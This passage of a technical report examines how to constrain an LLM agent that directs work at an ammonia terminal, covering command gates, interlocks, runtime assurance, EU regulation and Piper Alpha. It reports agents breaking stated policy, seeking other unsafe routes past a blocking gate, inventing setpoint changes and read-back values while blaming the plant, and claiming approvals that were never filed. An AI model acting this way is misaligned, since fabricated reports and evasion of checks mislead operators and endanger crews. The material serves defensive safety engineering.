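| SC-2.1: A single closed valve must not be all that separates ammonia from an open line. | It concerns how the piping is built, and a worn seat sends no signal. | A second valve and regular leak tests |
| The crew must understand the task. | A correct repetition does not prove understanding. | Fixed wording, training and the crew's right to refuse |
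| The gauge must be right in 99 per cent of readings. | One reading can't reveal a rate. | Calibration and testing |
| The agent must not look for ways around the gate. | The gate sees orders, not the search for a gap. | Limits on what the agent can reach (A-5) |

Schneider's theory does not cover the constraint on the gauge, because its monitors check each run separately and the constraint is on a rate, which is a property of many runs. Negri's detection rate is also a property of many runs, so testing has to establish it before the robots start work.

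If nobody can find a better form, a device or a test for a constraint, the terminal's one remaining option is to remove the order that could violate the constraint from the agent's list and have a person give that order instead.

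## Where the checks sit and how well they work

Most orders stay on the agent's list, so the terminal has to check them. It can do this in four places: the agent's instructions, a gate on the agent's commands, the controller that runs the pumps and valves, and a protection system separate from all of these.

Suppose the level gauge reads 300 cubic metres and the agent orders a transfer of 120 into the tank. Its instructions are to leave room below the fill limit, but the language model may miscalculate. The gate calculates that only 115 will fit and refuses the order. If the gate has failed, the plant controller starts the pump and orders a stop when the reading reaches 400. If that fails too, the level trip closes the inlet. The trip reads its own sensor continuously, so it need only allow for that sensor's error (say five cubic metres) and the five that flow in while the valve closes. It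 can act at 425 − 5 − 5 = 415.

| Place | Information available | When it acts | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Everything in the agent's context, including the purpose of the task | Only when the model runs, every few seconds or minutes | Long histories, conflicting goals, missing facts |
| A gate on commands | The order, plus the readings and records connected to the gate | Before each order takes effect, within milliseconds if the check is simple | Missing orders, other routes to the equipment, false records |
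| Limits in the plant controller | Measurements of its own equipment | Continuously | A wrong reading or a wrong limit |
| Independent protection | A few measurements from its own sensors | Continuously | A bypass, or a fault it shares with the controller |

The checks lower in the table have less information but are easier to test. A trip that compares one number with 415 is simple enough to test thoroughly, but it can't protect a crew at an open flange because it measures only the tank. The controller's level limit can't protect them either, for the same reason. The gate may be the last automatic check that can, and it depends on what people have recorded about the line.

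Instructions are still useful for giving the agent knowledge. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested four language models on nine tasks from the records of an air-handling plant in Korea. Each task contained a tempting mistake. When the prompt gave only the names and units of the measurements, the models avoided the main mistake in 60.5 per cent of trials. When it also described the sensors, their known faults and the connections between machines, they avoided it in 80.2 per cent. Most of the gain came from tasks whose answers were in the description.

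Information outside the prompt helped less. When Joo and Kim made the plant's journal available through a search tool, the models used the tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. The terminal should therefore put the agent's most important facts directly in its prompt. But with this method the main mistake still occurred in a fifth of trials, so a constraint that prevents deaths can't depend on it.

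### Gates that check the order of actions

A model can also break a rule that is stated plainly in its prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop whose policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt but tried to send the money to PayPal anyway.

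Their gate, Agent-C, blocked the refund. Developers give Agent-C formal rules about which actions must come before others, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Agent-C records every tool call the agent makes and its result. As the model writes its next call, a logic solver tests whether adding that call to the record would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model try again until the model produces a permitted call or runs out of attempts.

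Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated retail and airline tasks. It raised compliance with the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed successfully within the policy also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Compliance is perfect because Agent-C doesn't let through any call that breaks a written rule, so the result doesn't show that the rules are right.

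At the terminal, a similar rule could require somebody to confirm that a line is closed before a transfer starts. Suppose a technician confirms this at nine and a crew reopens the line at ten. At eleven, the record still shows a confirmation before the agent's command, so a rule that checks only the order of events would permit the transfer. Agent-C's retail rules avoid a similar problem by also querying the shop's database, for example to check who owns an order. No database at the terminal can detect an open flange, so the crew has to cancel the old confirmation before loosening any bolts.

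RoboGuard, developed mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, applies a gate to robots. A second language model, which the user's prompts can't reach, turns general safety rules into conditions for the robot's current surroundings, and a program changes any plan that conflicts with those conditions. This lets the gate adapt to a room its engineers have never seen. However, if the second model misses a person in the room, the program will enforce the wrong conditions.

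A simple gate is usually fast enough. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes one for cloud computing that added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The agent submits each request with its reasons. In the paper's own benchmark, a policy check against the true state of the system blocked 93 per cent of unsafe requests, and a second check blocked the remaining 7 per cent because they did not fit the agent's reasons. The second check is weaker, because a mistaken agent can give reasons that fit its mistake.

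He and Yu's guarantees assume that every change to the system passes through the gate and that the gate has all the information it needs. Cloud software can come close to meeting both assumptions. The first fails at the terminal whenever somebody starts a pump from its local panel, and the second fails whenever a flange is open and there is no record of it.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

Blocking bad actions doesn't mean that the agent will complete its task safely. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and recommend measuring the safe success rate:

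$$\text{safe success rate} = \frac{\text{tasks completed correctly without a safety violation}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

In one of the studies, which simulated customer service, a gate blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. An agent that does nothing scores zero on this measure, as does one that finishes every task by breaking a rule.

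Small failure rates add up over repeated attempts. If a gate has a 94 per cent chance of catching each unsafe attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 46 per cent. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that learns why the gate refused can adjust its next attempt. At the terminal, an agent that can't load through an unconfirmed line might ask one technician after another to confirm it, until one does so from the control room without inspecting the line. The terminal could count these requests and refer the matter to the supervisor after the first one fails.

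Agent-C did much better on tasks from the same family of benchmarks, and Kamath and colleagues also counted only successes within the policy. One likely reason is that Agent-C leads the model to a permitted call, whereas a plain refusal leaves it to search for another route. The studies may also have used different rules and models. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main claims as very low, and the 5 per cent result comes from a single study. That result shows that a gate can leave an agent unable to finish its work safely, but not how often this would happen at a plant.

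The review also found that errors arise before the gate, when language models translate written requirements into a formal planning language. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. A gate can't correct these errors, because it enforces whatever formula it receives. Engineers have to check the translation against the original constraint, including by testing examples that the gate should refuse.

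### Sixty-one commands at a real plant

Joo and Kim also let agents change settings at the Korean plant, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of humidity) of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. In six runs, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C.

Each run allowed the agent to change only one setpoint. The agent knew the goal but not which setpoint it could change or the limits on the changes, so it had to learn these from refusals. A fixed program, separate from the agent, checked every command in this order:

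1. Is the setpoint on the list for this run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed a setting recently?
4. Does the change respect the absolute limits, the maximum step, the hourly and cumulative limits on change, and the waiting time between changes?

If a command passed, the program wrote the new value to the plant's controller and read it back. It logged every command, whether accepted or refused. Of the 61 commands that reached the program, it refused 25:

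| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The agent named the chilled-water setpoint, which the run did not allow. | 11 |
| The agent named the setpoint of the drying rotor, which the run did not allow. | 3 |
| The agent named the fan setpoint, which the run did not allow. | 1 |
| The change exceeded the cumulative limit. | 9 |
| The change exceeded the maximum step. | 1 |

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded, in about an hour. The other two started with the chamber unusually warm after daytime experiments. In one, the agent then sent no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the target was reachable.

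The plant's own documentation advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, so the agents had a sensible reason to try it, and the 25 refusals were not 25 prevented accidents. The gate still mattered, because an agent that knows how machines affect one another will try to adjust all those that could help, including ones outside its authority. The trial did not test the protection for human changes, because no person changed a setting during any run.

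The agents' own reports were much less reliable than the program's log. In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes and invented read-back values for four of them. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved, and both times attributed the difference to the plant.

Joo and Kim also compared the agents' factual claims with the evidence available to the agents at the time. With the open model GLM-5.2, 24 to 68 per cent of the claims in a run lacked support. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which took fresh readings before every answer, the range was 4 to 19 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models judging the claims, but the other judge gave very similar results.

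Giving GLM-5.2 the current readings and asking again when it answered without using a tool also seemed to help. The unsupported share was 31 to 38 per cent in two runs with this help and 47 to 59 per cent in similar runs without it. But the assisted runs were shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

Feedback about an order must therefore come from the equipment, not from the agent that gave the order. This leads to constraint A-7: the terminal must treat an order as carried out only when an instrument has shown the result. If the agent reports that it has stopped a transfer, the next crew should not act on the report until the flow meter reads zero.

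How well a check works depends on which instrument it uses. Reading back a setpoint shows only that the controller has stored the number. With the pump in local mode, the controller could store a stop command and return it correctly while the pump keeps running. A position switch on the inlet valve is better evidence that flow has stopped, but a worn valve can leak when closed. The flow meter measures the flow directly, and a changing tank level can reveal a faulty meter.

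The log also has to distinguish the agent from people. CISA recommends that logs identify AI systems separately from ordinary users and machines. Without this, a gate like Joo and Kim's could treat the agent's command as a human one, or let the agent override a technician's recent change. An investigator would also struggle to tell the agent's commands from a person's after an accident.

### Interlocks and independent protection

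An interlock prevents an action unless a condition holds, as when a microwave oven won't start with its door open. The terminal could connect a switch on the ship's hose coupling to the power supply of the loading pump, so the pump can't run until the coupling is locked. Because this interlock acts on the motor, it works whether the start command comes from the agent, the control room or the local panel. A similar power switch on the supply pump could also enforce SC-1.1, which requires a stop order to work in every mode.

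An interlock responds only to the condition it measures. The switch can detect whether the coupling is locked, but not whether its seal is sound. People also bypass interlocks for maintenance, and an agent that schedules maintenance could cause a bypass without sending any command to the pump. A named person should approve each bypass, and it should expire automatically.

The level trip has to work when everything else has failed, so it should share neither sensors nor software with the agent, the gate or the plant controller. Suppose the level gauge sticks at 380. The agent issues an order as if there were room, the gate accepts it, and the controller does not act because the reading never reaches 400. If the trip used the same gauge, it would not act either, and one fault would have defeated all four checks.

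The earlier estimate of one overfilled tank in 100,000 transfers assumed that the controller's failures (one in 1,000) and the trip's (one in 100) were independent. Now suppose that a fifth of the controller's failures come from a stuck gauge that the trip also uses. The trip then fails in all of those cases, and the chance of overfilling becomes

$$\frac{1}{1000}\,(0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.01) \approx \frac{1}{4800}.$$

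Sharing the gauge would make overfilling about 20 times as likely. A separate gauge of the same type might not solve the problem, because both could stick on a cold morning. Two gauges that work on different physical principles, such as a float gauge and a radar gauge, would be better.

Software can create the same dependence. If the trip ran on the gate's server, a crash or a bad update could disable both, and an agent that found a vulnerability in the gate might gain access to the trip. A second language model is also a poor substitute for independent protection because it may misread the same maintenance note in the same way. The trip's settings belong on equipment that the agent's network can't reach.

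The trip can safely send its status to the agent over a one-way link. CISA similarly recommends pushing data out of a plant's network so that an AI system has no permanent route in. A directing agent needs a route for its orders, but that route should end at the gate. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

A protection system can fail without anyone noticing, because it normally has nothing to do. If a trip fails at a constant rate of λ a year and people find such failures only in tests every *T* years, it is out of action for a fraction of about

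$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

of the time, as long as λ*T* is small. A trip that fails once in ten years and has an annual test is unavailable about 5 per cent of the time. Reducing this to the 1 per cent in the terminal's estimate requires a test about every ten weeks. An agent that postpones the test to finish loading ships could therefore weaken the protection without touching it, so the test schedule should be outside its control.

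### When a simpler controller takes over

Runtime assurance intervenes earlier than a trip, which acts at the last moment. It pairs a capable controller that engineers don't fully trust with a simple one that they do. A monitor switches control to the simple controller just before it would be too late for that controller to prevent the hazard. Google's cooling system followed a similar principle by automatically returning to a neutral state.

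For the terminal's tank, the simple controller closes the inlet. It takes over at the 400 cubic metre limit, because closing the inlet then keeps the liquid below 425 cubic metres even in the worst case. The agent can plan transfers freely below that limit. The guarantee depends on the level readings, the monitor and the valve, not on how the agent reasons.

Delay is another reason to switch. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that plan how to recover from equipment faults. A fixed program checks each plan against interlocks, operating limits and a simulation of the process. If no plan passes within a set time, a separate safety system takes over. In simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor, two small OpenAI models found valid plans quickly enough for each process. The terminal's agent would have less time in a serious fault.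 At a reading of 380 and an inflow of five cubic metres a minute, it has four minutes before the tank reaches the switching point.

Runtime assurance works only if the simple controller has a safe action to take. Stopping all flows is not always safe, because it could cause U-9. The terminal also has to decide when to return control to the agent. If it does so as soon as the reading falls to 399, control could pass back and forth every few minutes, so the supervisor should first find out why the simple controller took over.

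A control barrier condition avoids the abrupt switch by limiting the agent more tightly as the danger gets closer. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. For the terminal, let *h* = 400 − *V*, where *V* is the volume in the tank. The condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h.$$

This means that the remaining room may shrink only in proportion to its size. The constant *a* sets how fast it may shrink, and here it is 0.1 per minute. If ammonia flows in at rate *q* and none flows out, *h* falls at rate *q*, so the condition becomes

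$$q \le 0.1\,(400 - V).$$

At 380 cubic metres, *h* is 20 and the inflow may be at most two cubic metres a minute. If the agent orders five, the controller delivers two. The cap changes with the volume as follows:

| Volume in the tank | Highest permitted inflow with no outflow |
|---|---|
| 350 cubic metres or less | 5 a minute, the pump's maximum |
| 380 cubic metres | 2 a minute |
| 390 cubic metres | 1 a minute |
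| 400 cubic metres | None |
| 405 cubic metres | None, and at least 0.5 a minute must flow out |

As long as the condition holds, the room left after a time *t* is at least

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-at}.$$

If *h* starts positive, it can approach zero but can't become negative, so the volume never passes 400. The cap slows filling: going from 350 to 395 takes about 23 minutes, compared with 9 at full flow. A larger *a* would let the pump run at full speed for longer, but would then require it to slow down more sharply.

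The same condition prevents U-7, in which the agent stops loading a ship while the factory keeps filling the tank. At 380 cubic metres, with one cubic metre a minute flowing to the ship, the permitted inflow is three cubic metres a minute. If the agent then orders the ship's flow to stop, the controller must first reduce the inflow to two. The controller needs no separate rule about ships because the condition applies to the net flow into the tank.

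The proof assumes that the controller knows the exact volume and can change the flow at once. Neither is true at the terminal, so *h* measures the room left below 400 rather than below the fill limit of 425. The pump must also be able to run at reduced speed, and at 405 the terminal needs somewhere to send the excess ammonia. The method suits levels, pressures, speeds and distances, but not an open flange that no sensor detects, because the controller then can't calculate *h*.

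### May AI perform a safety function?

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Their reasons were that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and may invent plausible but false information. Joo and Kim's agent, which invented read-back values, is an example of the second problem.

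The guidance advises plants to limit active control by AI without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. It also advises them to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual operation, and to add AI system failures to their safety procedures. It does not rule out AI in control or automatic protection in general. It counts some fixed-logic protection systems as AI, but those that don't use machine learning are mostly outside its scope.

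This advice is voluntary, and it doesn't define where a safety decision begins. Closing the inlet of an overfull tank is clearly a safety decision. Starting a transfer looks like an ordinary production decision, but it is also a safety decision when a crew has the line open. For the terminal, a reasonable interpretation is that the agent may propose the transfer, but a fixed program or a person has to decide whether the safety constraints allow it.

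European law, by contrast, allows AI to perform a safety function under certain conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Software can be a safety component if a company sells it separately for such a function, its failure would endanger people, and the machine could run without it.

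According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and, under certain conditions, machinery with such systems built in. The regulation allows such strict treatment on grounds that include uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a German maker of safety equipment.

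The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or also systems trained beforehand that no longer learn. Most industrial models are of the second kind, so the interpretation determines how many products need an outside assessment. A language model that serves as a gate might or might not need one.

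The terminal's directing agent probably has no safety function in this sense if it only schedules transfers, but it could have one if the owners also have it answer alarms in place of an operator. Under the regulation, unplanned digital changes to existing machinery can count as substantial modifications. Adding an agent to an old pump might qualify if doing so creates a hazard that requires a new protective device and a change to the existing safety controls.

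A 2026 law changed how the EU's machinery rules relate to its AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that most of the Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that manufacturers should not, in principle, have to assess the same product separately under two laws.

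Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because workers can die when an AI system that protects them fails. The danger is real, but the law moves the requirements instead of abolishing them. The new deadline matches the date the Act's own high-risk rules start to apply. How well workers are protected will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, a manufacturer can follow recognised standards under the AI Act, where they exist, to show that a high-risk AI system meets the machinery rules.

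## Why orders that are safe for each team can be hazardous together

Each check at the terminal tests a single order, but two orders that pass separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the operations team wants to switch the level controller to manual for an hour, which is safe while the level trip works. The maintenance team wants to bypass the trip for its regular test, which is safe while the controller works. The agent sends both orders within a minute. The gate checks both before either crew has started, so each time it finds the other protection in service and lets the order through. Half an hour later, neither protection is working. If a transfer then fails to end by itself, the tank can go from 300 cubic metres to its fill limit of 425 in 25 minutes.

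Neither crew has made a mistake. To prevent such combinations, the terminal first has to recognise orders that affect more than the team carrying them out.

### What makes an action cross-team

An action ordered for one team is cross-team if it affects equipment, people or hazards that another team is responsible for. It doesn't matter who sends the order or how many people receive it. If the agent tells all three crews to test their radios, the action is not cross-team, because each crew affects only its own equipment. But bypassing the level trip is cross-team even if a maintenance supervisor orders only her own technician to do it, because the operations team relies on the trip.

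The equipment an order affects matters more than the equipment it names, as a shared power supply shows. A technician switches off an electrical panel to replace a light in the maintenance workshop, and the same panel powers the gas detectors at the berth. The ship-loading team loses its warning of a leak, although nobody gave that team an order or touched anything at the berth. Analysts can find such links by listing everything each panel powers.

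An order to carry a pump by crane over an occupied berth counts as a cross-team order because, in the worst conditions, the load falls on the crew below. This case is less clear-cut because the crew is unaffected if the lift goes well. The same lift over an empty berth affects nobody. A fixed list of cross-team orders would therefore not be enough, because whether an order affects another team can depend on where people are at the time.

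The effect is hardest to notice when a change only removes another team's backup. While the trip is out of service, the pumps run, the level looks normal and no alarm sounds. But the operations team, which is responsible for preventing an overfilled tank (H-1), has one less safeguard. This is why the definition includes hazards as well as equipment and people.

In doubtful cases, analysts can ask whether the action would change anything in the other team's hazard analysis. Bypassing the trip would, because the analysis of H-1 depends on the trip working. Parking a maintenance van in the ship-loading team's space would not, unless the van blocked an escape route. Without some limit like this, almost any action on a shared site would count as cross-team.

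### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, operated by Occidental. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed it and killed 167 people, including two rescuers. Lord Cullen's public inquiry sat for 180 days but could establish only the most likely cause, because most of the physical evidence had sunk. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes the inquiry's findings, and Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* describes the equipment in more detail.

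The platform separated condensate, a flammable liquid that is mainly propane, from its gas. Two pumps, A and B, could inject the condensate into the oil pipeline, one running and the other on standby. On 6 July, pump A was out of service for maintenance. A crew also removed pump A's pressure relief valve for recertification while pump B kept the condensate flowing (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2018). The valve had been one floor above the pump, about eight metres up and 15 metres away. The crew covered the opening with a blank flange, a metal plate that closes the end of a pipe, but apparently did not tighten it fully.

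The two jobs had separate permits, which are written authorizations for specified work, and neither permit mentioned the other. According to the inquiry evidence summarised in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990), the control room normally sorted permits into pigeonholes by location, so permits for jobs on different floors went into different ones.

The crew did not have time to refit the valve that day. The crew's supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room, apparently during the shift handover, without telling the operators that the job was unfinished. Staff normally filed suspended permits in the safety office, by trade or contractor. The outgoing shift told the incoming one about the pump but not about the valve, and no one had recorded the valve work in the control room or maintenance logs.

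At about 21.45, pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They knew that pump A was out of service but that its overhaul had not begun, so bringing it back seemed reasonable. A production supervisor and then the maintenance supervisor signed off the pump's permit. The inquiry concluded that the operators probably started pump A and that condensate escaped from the blank flange. As little as 30 kilograms may have leaked before the first explosion at about 22.00.

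| Party | What it knew | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| The crew working on the relief valve | The valve was off and a plate covered the opening. | Pump B would stop that night. |
| Day-shift operators | Pump A was out of service. | The valve job was unfinished at the end of the shift. |
| Night-shift operators | The overhaul of pump A had not begun. | The relief valve was missing. |

Removing the valve was safe while pump A stood idle, and starting pump A would have been safe if the overhaul had been the only job on it. The missing constraint was that nobody may start pump A while any opening in its pipework is unsealed. Neither permit contained this constraint, and nobody in the control room that night had the information to apply it.

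Occidental's written procedure came closer, because it required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the work site together and sign off permits in person. But both groups were busy with their own handovers, and supervisors got used to leaving permits on a desk. Even after a proper inspection, only the day shift would have known about the valve, and somebody would still have had to tell the night shift. A lock on the pump's isolation valves, left in place until the relief valve was back, would have kept the pump out of service whatever the operators believed, but the platform did not use such locks. The energy secretary told the British Parliament that Cullen had identified the underlying causes as failures of communication and weaknesses in management control (Hansard, 1990).

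The accident also shows a weakness in the ammonia terminal's constraint C-2.1, which requires someone at the line to confirm that it is closed. A technician beside pump A could have confirmed in good faith that everything in view was closed. The terminal should give the technician a list of every opening on the line, including those on other floors.

A precaution for the diving team also made the disaster worse. A fire pump that started automatically could pull in a diver within five metres of its inlet, so staff switched the pumps to manual whenever anyone was diving, which was most of the time. This removed a backup that everyone aboard depended on. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept people from reaching the pumps to start them. Other platforms used the manual setting only while divers were close to the inlets, and a 1983 audit had recommended that Piper Alpha end its practice. Automatic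 pumps might not have saved the platform, however, because about half of the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected module were blocked when staff tested them that May.

Two platforms that shared an oil pipeline with Piper Alpha, Tartan and Claymore, did not begin to shut down production until about 40 and 60 minutes after the explosion on Piper Alpha. Their managers assumed they would be told to stop if necessary, but the explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications. Oil flowed back onto Piper Alpha, probably through a shutdown valve that had not closed tightly, and fed a fire under its gas pipelines until they burst. Macleod and Richardson think that closing the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference. An analyst looking for cross-team actions should therefore include cases where one team needs an order that another team never gives.

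### Unsafe combinations of control actions

Ordinary STPA examines one control action at a time, but an analyst can include one team's action in the context of another's. The terminal's U-2, a transfer through a line that a crew has open, is such a combination. *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* (Baumgart and Punnekkat) therefore goes too far when it concludes that examining actions one at a time prevents STPA from finding scenarios that involve a combination of them. Still, the method doesn't require analysts to check every pairing, so they could easily overlook a bypassed trip together with a level controller in manual mode.

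*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends STPA to search for these combinations. An unsafe combination of control actions occurs when the orders that several controllers give, or fail to give, together lead to a hazard in a stated context. If two controllers can each give the same two orders, there are 16 combinations, from neither controller giving any order to both giving both. The analyst considers when each combination would be hazardous. A separate table covers timing, such as one controller starting an action before the other ends one.

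With *n* actions, each either given or not given, the number of combinations is $2^n$:

$$2^4 = 16, \qquad 2^{10} = 1{,}024, \qquad 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

Timing adds many more. Ten actions can start in 3,628,800 different orders, so nobody could examine them all by hand.

Kopeikin calls the extended method STPA-Teaming in a 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*. The method uses an algorithm that automates part of the search and limits the work through abstraction, or leaving out details that don't matter yet.

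Hazard H-2, ammonia in an open line, illustrates the principle. The terminal's analysts could begin by asking whether anybody has opened the loading line and whether it contains ammonia. Of the four possible combinations, only an open line containing ammonia is H-2.

The analysts then consider how the line could come to be open and how it could come to contain ammonia. The maintenance team can open the line by unbolting a flange, and the ship-loading team can open it by disconnecting the hose. Ammonia can be in the line because the agent opened a remote valve, because the operations team opened a hand valve, or because nobody emptied the line. That gives six pairs to examine in detail, and the analysts can skip every combination in which the line is closed or empty.

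This saves work only if the broad description keeps the details that matter. On Piper Alpha, the broad description "Pump A is out of service for maintenance" left out the second job.

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a design for a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis might find new causes whatever method it used. A fairer test would have two similar groups of analysts study the same system for the same amount of time, with only one group using the STPA-Teaming extension.

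### How these combinations arise

STPA-Teaming looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Adding conflicting orders, beliefs and timing gives a useful way to sort the causes at the terminal:

| Cause | Example at the terminal | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers act on one process. | The agent stops the supply pump, and an operator who is testing it starts it again from the local panel. | Only one controller in charge at a time |
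| Nobody controls a boundary. | Operations looks after the loading line and ship-loading looks after the hose, so each leaves the valve between them to the other. | A named owner for the valve |
| Orders conflict. | Operations releases vapour into the scrubber while maintenance drains the scrubber for cleaning. | A rule for which order has to wait |
| Teams have different beliefs about a shared state. | Maintenance calls a line "isolated" when its valves are closed, but operations uses the word when its pump has no power. | One definition and one record |
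| Orders come in the wrong sequence. | A crew opens the loading line before the transfer that empties it has finished. | A condition that must hold before the later job starts |

The quarry that Baumgart and Punnekkat analysed shows how beliefs can diverge during a transfer of authority. A fleet control system directs driverless haulers, and a remote operator can ask to take over one of them. If the system mistakenly tells a hauler to switch to remote control, the hauler can be moving with no controller connected to it. The system treats the hauler as checked out, while the operator may not know about the switch.

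Baumgart and Punnekkat found 15 unsafe control actions in a simplified version of this case. They recommend also checking whether all the machines have a consistent view of the shared state. They do this with Petri nets, diagrams that can show which states may occur together.

Kopeikin and colleagues write sequences with *S* for the start of an action and *E* for its end. For a repair on the loading line, the terminal needs

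$$E(\text{emptying}) < S(\text{repair}) \quad\text{and}\quad E(\text{repair}) < S(\text{loading}).$$

The emptying transfer must finish before the crew opens the line, and the crew must finish its work and close the line before anyone loads a ship. The restart on Piper Alpha broke a condition like the second, because the pump started before the relief valve was back in place.

That accident also involved different beliefs and a boundary that nobody controlled, so one case can belong in several rows. Analysts don't need to agree on the best row, but they should consider the remedy in each row that fits. A shared record would have shown the night shift that the valve was missing, and a lock could have helped even if nobody read the record.

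Kopeikin and colleagues also classified 101 interactions between controllers described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already flying. The sample doesn't represent all aircraft systems, but it suggests that designers are moving towards arrangements in which controllers share or transfer authority. At a terminal, an operator and an agent transfer authority when the agent takes over a pump and later gives it back.

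### One agent for every team

A single agent directing all three crews can still give them conflicting jobs, as happened in the example at the start of this section. The agent therefore has to compare its orders with one another.

An agent could do this faster than people can. On Piper Alpha, the necessary information was spread over two permits, two floors and two shifts. An agent with access to every permit could have found both jobs in seconds, provided the records linked the relief valve to pump A. It also would not have had to pass on information about the valve at a shift handover. A single agent can delay one team's job until another team has finished, while separate planners would have to negotiate.

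But an agent that sees every record can still lack what crews know. The platform's logs had no record of the valve, and no permit would have shown that its replacement plate was loose. A technician who had just come down from the floor above might have known about both. At the terminal, crews share some of what they know only in conversation, and an agent that schedules everyone's work could give them fewer chances to talk.

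One agent's mistake can also affect all the teams at once. Suppose the agent wrongly treats the ammonia loading line as empty. It tells maintenance to open a flange and tells the other two crews that the line is safe to work near. The orders are consistent, so nobody notices a contradiction. If each crew instead checked the line independently and missed the ammonia one time in ten, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 times. Real checks are less independent than this, but crews that rely on the agent's statement don't check at all.

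The agent also has no authority over some of the parties involved. The factory controls its own deliveries to the terminal, and the ship's crew controls the valves on board. Tartan belonged to a different company from Piper Alpha, so even an agent directing all of Occidental's platforms could not have ordered Tartan to stop.

One agent is useful for comparing orders across teams, but the crews should still keep their own instruments, their direct contact with one another and their right to refuse orders, because these can reveal facts the agent lacks.

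### When each side has its own agent

A ship's owner may also use an agent, which would exchange messages with the terminal's agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) examines how such arrangements fail in software. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in eight families, including legal work, customer records, security and contract negotiation.

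Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own isolated container with private documents, tools and credentials. The agents could communicate only by messages. Their interests agreed in some scenarios and partly or wholly conflicted in others. The researchers compared what the agents wrote with logs of what happened in each container, so they could check whether a document was really unavailable when an agent said it was.

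They identified 20 ways in which the agents failed, in four categories:

| Category | Types of failure | Example from the study | What it could look like at the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent contacts nobody, although a directory lists agents that could help. | The terminal's agent does not ask whether the ship's valve is open. |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | A report calls documents "not provided" when an agent that nobody contacted has them. | The two agents record different amounts for the same transfer. |
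| Verification | 4 | An agent relies on website text that another agent quoted, without opening the site. | The terminal's agent accepts that the hose is connected without checking the coupling switch. |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent reports that it has filed an approval, but no record of the approval exists. | The ship's agent reports a leak test that nobody carried out. |

The verification result matters most for physical work. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents checked another agent's factual claims against a source only when the procedure required it. Otherwise, they sometimes repeated a calculation but did not check whether a reported document or condition was real. If the ship's agent reports that its valve is open, the terminal should not expect its own agent to confirm the report unprompted.

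Agents also tended to ask for missing information only when the task description specified who had it. In larger teams, the lead agent more often submitted its work before other agents had answered its requests. A required field in the start command could address both problems by naming the ship's officer and preventing the transfer from starting until that officer replies.

One family of 83 scenarios compared central coordination with agents that worked across boundaries, as new specialists joined a team handling data requests. Neither arrangement did better overall. The tasks involved no crews who could see something the agents could not, so the result does not show whether a plant should use one agent or several.

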